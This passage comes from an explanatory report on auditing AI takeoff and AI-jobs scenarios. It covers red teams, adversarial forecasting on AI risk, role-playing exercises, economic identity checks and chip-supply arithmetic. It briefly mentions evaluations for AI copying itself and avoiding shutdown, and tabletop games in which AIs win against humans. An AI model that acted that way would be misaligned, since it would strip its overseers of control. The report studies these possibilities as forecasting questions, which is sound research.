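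The Senate Intelligence Committee later reviewed the procedures used in the episode but did not try to judge which side was right. The most obvious procedural fault was that all the critics on Pipes's team leaned the same way. A second team of people who thought the CIA was exaggerating would have been closer to the truth. Anyone recruiting a red team for an AI scenario can avoid this mistake by including people who expect faster progress than the author does and people who expect slower progress.

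### Pairing people who disagree about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey of economists, brought opposing sides together in a 2022 tournament. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

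The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive version in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts worried about the technology. Over eight weeks the two groups read, forecast and argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

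| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

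At the end, the worried experts' figure was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Some forecasts also changed for reasons that had little to do with the arguments. Six worried participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Those are the steps a scenario writer needs to explain most fully.

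The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects, the subject of most AI jobs scenarios, did not seem to be a strong crux.

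Rosenberg and colleagues use an example to show how informative the better questions were. A worried participant starts with a forecast of 25 percent and considers a question that has a 20 percent chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2 percent, and a no would raise it to 29.7 percent. These numbers satisfy the law of total probability, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The sceptic in the same example starts at 1 percent and also has coherent numbers, so coherence checks could not settle their dispute.

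Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that the team did not ask how the crux questions were related. An AI that passes one test for dangerous abilities is probably more likely to pass the next, for example. Without knowing these relationships, nobody can work out how far participants should change their forecasts if several of the events happen together.

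### Role-playing an AI crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people play the governments, companies and other actors in a scenario and decide what each would do. This can reveal responses that the scenario's author ignored. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise designed by RAND, an American research organisation. Participants play members of the committee of senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players work out what the crisis means, discuss options that their staffs present and recommend a response. Repeating the exercise helps the organisers distinguish choices that most groups make from those that depend on who is playing.

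The AI Futures Project offers its own exercise on the AI 2027 website, which others can run themselves or with the group's help. The starting assumptions can largely determine the result. In one game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, China had those qualities instead, but it had much less influence over the other players than the United States did, and the AIs won easily.

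Exercises can also test a plan against a scenario. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play through the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the exercise, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. Mass campaigning, one of the movement's usual tactics, worked poorly under political crackdowns.

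A tester could run the Citrini memo as a role-playing exercise, with one player as Congress and another as the Federal Reserve. If the players send out cheques or cut interest rates in the first hour, the author has to explain why the real institutions would not. However, someone playing Congress has no voters or party leaders to answer to, so the exercise is better at producing possible responses than at predicting which one will happen.

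Outside criticism can also come while the authors are still writing. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, held structured feedback sessions with independent AI experts and used their comments to revise its scenarios.

### Evidence that criticism improves forecasts

There is little direct evidence on how red teams affect forecast accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign critics to some forecasters, have the others work alone for the same number of hours, and compare their accuracy once the outcomes were known. The closest large experiment was part of forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011. Forecasters randomly assigned to teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. But team members also shared news and encouraged one another, so criticism may have been only part of the reason.

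*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had designed studies with researchers who held opposing views. About 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some had learned the conditions under which each side's theory holds. These answers show that collaboration can change minds, but not whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

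Criticism can also improve a forecast's reasoning without improving its answer. Correcting the errors that critics found in the AI 2027 model delayed its predicted date for a superhuman coder by more than two years, but by November 2026 the AI Futures Project again expected one by the end of 2027. The corrected date was probably further from the truth than the original.

The 2022 tournament provides some evidence on accuracy, because the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. Four questions concerned AI's scores on three benchmarks and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6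 percent. The two groups had debated each other for four months without correcting this shared error.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain that didn't require forecasters to persuade one another. A tester with a red team should therefore collect each member's forecast and report the median alongside the team's criticisms.

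The tournament did not show which side to believe about the long term, because participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

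## How to audit an AI takeoff or jobs scenario

Role-playing exercises and red teams take many people and weeks of work, so they belong at the end of an audit, after simpler checks. One person with a spreadsheet could have found several of the faults in the earlier cases in an afternoon.

| Case | What does not fit | Check that finds it | Fatal or repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 1989 traffic forecasts | Traffic outgrows the roads, yet nobody drives less | Feedback | Repairable, if drivers put up with the jams |
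| IIASA energy scenarios | Energy costs do not feed back into growth, and a 16 percent cost change removes most of North America's nuclear power | Feedback, sensitivity | Repairable |
| Internet traffic doubling every 100 days | Each user needs 16 modems | Physical supply | Fatal, if the claim is about traffic |
| US data centre forecasts | One country takes 90 percent of the world's new AI chips | Physical supply | Repairable, with faster chip production |
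| Survey of economists | Rapid-scenario growth exceeds productivity plus employment growth by 1.1 points | Identity | Repairable, because the figures are medians |
| Survey of AI researchers | AI can do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116 | Probability | Fatal for anyone who holds both views |
| AI 2027 | Software research gets harder in one model but not in the other | Feedback | Fatal for the pair of models, not for the story |
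| Citrini memo | Output stays in the accounts but nobody receives it | Identity | Fatal, but easy to reword |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | Investment takes three-quarters of GDP | Identity | Repairable, with enormous foreign lending |

In most of these cases, the author calculated one quantity but held fixed another that the first would have changed. The cases differ in how much information a tester needs. Anyone can calculate the growth implied by a doubling every 100 days, but Keepin needed IIASA's input data and titotal needed the AI 2027 code.

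### Eight steps, cheapest first

1. Copy every number in the scenario into a table, with its unit, place, start date, end date and exact wording.
2. Apply the identities. Output must equal workers times output per worker, spending must equal income, and each stock must equal last year's stock plus additions minus losses.
3. Compare physical needs with supply, including chips, electricity, building sites and hours of human work.
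4. Check the probabilities. If the scenario has several steps, ask for the chance of each one given the steps before it.
5. Feed the outcome back into whatever the author held constant, and recalculate until the numbers settle.
6. Ask whether anyone would pay each price and accept each wage.
7. Move each disputed input across the range that experts find plausible, and note which conclusions change.
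8. Give the results to outside critics from both sides of the debate.

After each step, the tester records every problem as fatal or repairable and, for each repairable one, writes down the assumption that would fix it. If the second step has a fatal error, the tester should send it back to the author before anyone continues, because the later steps use the same numbers.

The first step alone can reveal problems. Anthropic's web page on its economic scenarios gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for an economy growing 15 percent a year. With yearly compounding, doubling takes about five years. The 4.5 is right if the model's more exact figure of 15.4 percent is a continuously compounded rate, so the page probably mixes yearly and continuous rates.

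Definitions matter as much as units. An August 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that official statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. The omission lowers measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Two scenarios for 2028 could describe the same economy with growth rates up to 2 points apart if only one counts the missing income.

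For the second step, the Atlanta Fed's *Labor Market Sliders*, a free online tool, links employment growth, unemployment and GDP growth.

### Ten percent growth with 20 percent unemployment

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a possible future in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year", the budget balances and 20 percent of people have no job. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published the remark along with his warning that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years.

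Amodei presumably meant an unemployment rate of 20 percent, not 20 percent of all people without jobs, since about 40 percent of American adults are already not working, many of them retired or studying. He gave no probability for the combination, so the only probability check available is the conjunction rule.

Suppose output grows 10 percent a year for five years while unemployment rises from 4 to 20 percent and the labour force stays the same size. Output rises by 61 percent (1.1^5 = 1.61). The share of the labour force with a job falls from 96 to 80 percent, so employment falls by about 17 percent. Output per worker therefore rises by 93 percent, or 14 percent a year, about seven times the recent trend. If unemployment reached 20 percent after one year, the short end of Amodei's range, output per worker would have to rise by 32 percent in that year.

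These numbers satisfy the identity, but they imply that average pay could rise even as the labour share falls, which Amodei's remark does not suggest. If the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, total pay still rises by 21 percent, from 60 (60 percent of 100) to 72.5 (45 percent of 161). With 17 percent fewer people sharing it, average pay rises by about 45 percent. The labour share would have to fall to 31 percent before average pay stopped rising.

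### Investment, the budget and wages

Faster growth needs more buildings and machines. If capital stays at three times yearly output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, investment must equal:

3 × (growth rate + 5 percent)

Investment takes 21 percent of output at 2 percent growth and 45 percent at 10 percent growth. If the country funds the increase itself and makes it all at once, households and government have less to spend than before until the fourth year. If workers save nothing, the owners of capital have to reinvest 82 percent of their income, measured before depreciation, to sustain 10 percent growth.

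The investment figure depends on how much capital firms need and what kind. If AI lets firms produce more with the equipment they have, and capital falls to 2.5 times output over the five years, investment averages about 31 percent of output. If a fifth of all capital is computing equipment that loses 20 percent of its value a year, investment has to take 54 percent of output.

The balanced budget also depends on the assumption that federal spending grows more slowly than the economy. The federal government spends roughly 23 percent of GDP and collects 17 percent. If its spending only keeps up with inflation while output grows by 61 percent, spending falls to about 14 percent of GDP. If taxes take 20 percent of pay and 12.5 percent of capital income, which gives today's 17 percent, they would bring in about 16 percent of GDP after the shift towards capital. The surplus would be enough to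 pay the 27 million newly unemployed people about $30,000 each. But if pensions and health spending grow with the economy, there is no surplus.

Wages are the hardest part to explain. Employers would be paying 45 percent more per worker while one worker in five was looking for a job, even though job seekers would normally accept less. Anthropic's model produces a milder version of this combination by making it hard for office workers to change occupations. Even in its extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15 percent, overall unemployment is only 11.9 percent. Amodei's scenario therefore needs stronger barriers to changing occupations, such as years of retraining. Robots that took over physical jobs could also raise unemployment, but they would remove the shortage of workers that pushes up pay outside offices.

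The combination is therefore repairable, and its author would have to defend these assumptions:

- Output per worker grows by 14 percent a year for five years.
- Owners or foreign lenders finance investment of around 45 percent of output.
- Unemployed people can't move into the jobs where pay is rising.
- Government spending grows far more slowly than the economy.

### Later versions of the pairing

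Amodei has since changed the numbers. In January 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that growth of 5 to 10 percent could come with 10 percent unemployment, a combination he said had never happened before, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and*. The table applies the same assumptions to each version over five years.

| Version | Growth a year | Final unemployment | Output | Employment | Output per worker | Investment share |
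|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2% | 4% | +10% | 0% | +10% | 21% |
| January 2026, low | 5% | 10% | +28% | −6% | +36% | 30% |
| January 2026, high | 10% | 10% | +61% | −6% | +72% | 45% |
| May 2025 | 10% | 20% | +61% | −17% | +93% | 45% |

The low version is easier to believe because its investment share is nine points above the recent trend's, compared with 24 points for the two versions with 10 percent growth. But an essay by Amodei from the same month treated sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year as plausible, according to saanyaojha in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. At 20 percent, the formula gives an investment share of 75 percent.

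By May 2026 Amodei was citing the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something after it becomes cheaper. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he argued, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time and they produce about ten times as much. Fortune (2026) reported that he also cited Amdahl's Law, the rule that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. The tenfold figure is right if AI's 90 percent takes no time. But all the jobs survive only if customers buy ten times as much. Suppose the price falls to a tenth, and each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by about half a percent. Sales then grow only 3.2-fold, and two-thirds of the jobs disappear.

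A month later he suggested that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, though firms were hiring fewer young people in the most exposed jobs.

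Both men's statements can be true. If unemployment is still near 4 percent in July 2027, it could reach 20 percent by May 2030, the end of Amodei's original range, but employment would have to fall by about 6 percent a year for almost three years.

### One stock of chips

Takeoff scenarios usually follow a leading company whose AI agents speed up its own research. The company uses the same stock of chips to train models, run experiments, run the agents and serve paying customers. An auditor can add up the chips needed for all four uses and compare the total with the number the company is likely to have.

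OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI converts other chips to H100s by peak computing power. Research and customers each used about half of OpenAI's computing during the year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs, which produce the released models, used about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If that share was the same in 2025, customers used the equivalent of 0.87 million chips, final training used 0.09 million, and experiments and other research used 0.78 million.

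The split between research and serving customers varies by company. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a ratio of about 60 to 40.

Now take an invented scenario for the end of 2026, in which a company that started with OpenAI's chips does four things at once:

- **Customers:** They use ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, the rate at which Bogaart and colleagues report that demand has been growing. Each unit of computing power also serves about 1.8 times as much agent work, going by the growth rates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so customers need 5.7 times the computing.
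- **Experiments:** They grow fourfold, in line with the company's chips.
- **Final training:** It grows 4.5-fold, the middle of the recent trend of four to five times a year.
- **Research agents:** The company runs 100,000 of them at once.

Estimating the number of chips per agent takes some guesswork. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. If the average was $3,000, an eight-hour day of agent work cost about $1,000. If half of that paid for chips at $2 an hour each, each agent used about 31 chips at a time.

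| Use | Chips, end of 2025 (millions) | Chips needed, end of 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 0.87 | 4.9 |
| Experiments and other research | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| Final training runs | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 research agents | counted above | 3.1 |
| **Total needed** | **1.74** | **11.5** |
| **Chips available** | **1.74** | **7.0** |

The supply of 7.0 million chips assumes that the company's computing power grows fourfold in 2026, the growth Epoch AI expects for OpenAI and Anthropic in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The scenario needs 4.5 million more chips than that, and would need 1.4 million more even without any research agents. This smaller shortfall remains at either end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, because the needs and the supply both grow from the same starting figure.

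The author can repair the scenario by giving customers fewer chips. Research and training would leave them about 0.4 million, less than half the 2025 number, and the company would lose much of the revenue that pays for its chips. Running agents could also take less computing power, but the same savings would apply to customers, who might respond by using more. If the agents' ideas doubled the number of experiments, the company would need another 3.1 million chips.

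The estimate of 31 chips per agent could be far too high. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) calculated that OpenAI had enough computing to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. That is more than ten workers per chip. Part of the gap may come from how much text an agent rereads as it works. Sevilla estimated that the world's chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of each request. A scenario that gives only the number of agents doesn't specify where it falls in this 40-fold range.

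### How long the growth can last

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. If 2,000 researchers average $3,000 a day, they spend about $2 billion a year, or 4 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. If that spending kept doubling every month, it would equal the whole budget in under five months. Even if the starting figure is 16 times too high, reaching the budget would take only four more months. A takeoff scenario can therefore assume this growth rate for a few months but not for years.

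The limit for the whole industry is further away. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.6-fold, as it did in the latest year, they will need all of the world's supply between autumn 2029 and spring 2030. After that, their growth depends on total chip production.

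Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require investment in AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to at least $8 trillion in 2030, a quarter of current American GDP. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, so auditing a long takeoff scenario also requires auditing the economic growth it assumes.

A scenario in which a company pauses a dangerous model also has to account for where the model's chips go. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, a type of training, fell by 59 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models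 had been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning chips, and that the total in use fell by only about 2 percent. A scenario in which a pause slows all research therefore needs a reason for the company to leave the chips idle.

### Publishing a scenario that others can audit

A publisher can do the first step of the audit for its readers by putting every claim in one table, with units, dates and probabilities, and using that table for every version of the text. This would prevent differences like the one between Anthropic's web page, which gives the typical survey respondent's expected gain in GDP as 10 percent, and the technical report, which gives 8.6 percent.

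The publisher should also release its code or spreadsheet, mark which inputs are judgments, list what it held constant and keep a log of changes. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's* (2026) shows how this can work for data. Epoch AI explains its method, gives 90 percent ranges, says that some of those ranges involve guesswork, and lets anyone reuse the figures with credit.

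Review before publication can change the result. Anthropic sent a draft of its economic model to 18 economists, whom it named. Several pointed out that AI might raise the return on capital, and several said that pay might diverge between exposed and unexposed occupations. The team added both effects, and the published scenarios depend heavily on them. It also listed the objections it had not resolved, including more than one reviewer's view that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. But Anthropic chose the reviewers and summarised their comments itself, so readers cannot see what it left out.

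Paying critics, as the AI Futures Project did, gives outsiders a reason to look for errors after publication. The group also later graded its own predictions, which helps, although outside graders would be more convincing.

OpenAI has proposed that governments require AI companies to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. It also wants companies to agree on standard measurements. Its own report gives the median researcher's spending on agents but omits the total spending and the number of chips the agents use. With those two numbers, an auditor could replace the estimate of 31 chips per agent with a measurement.
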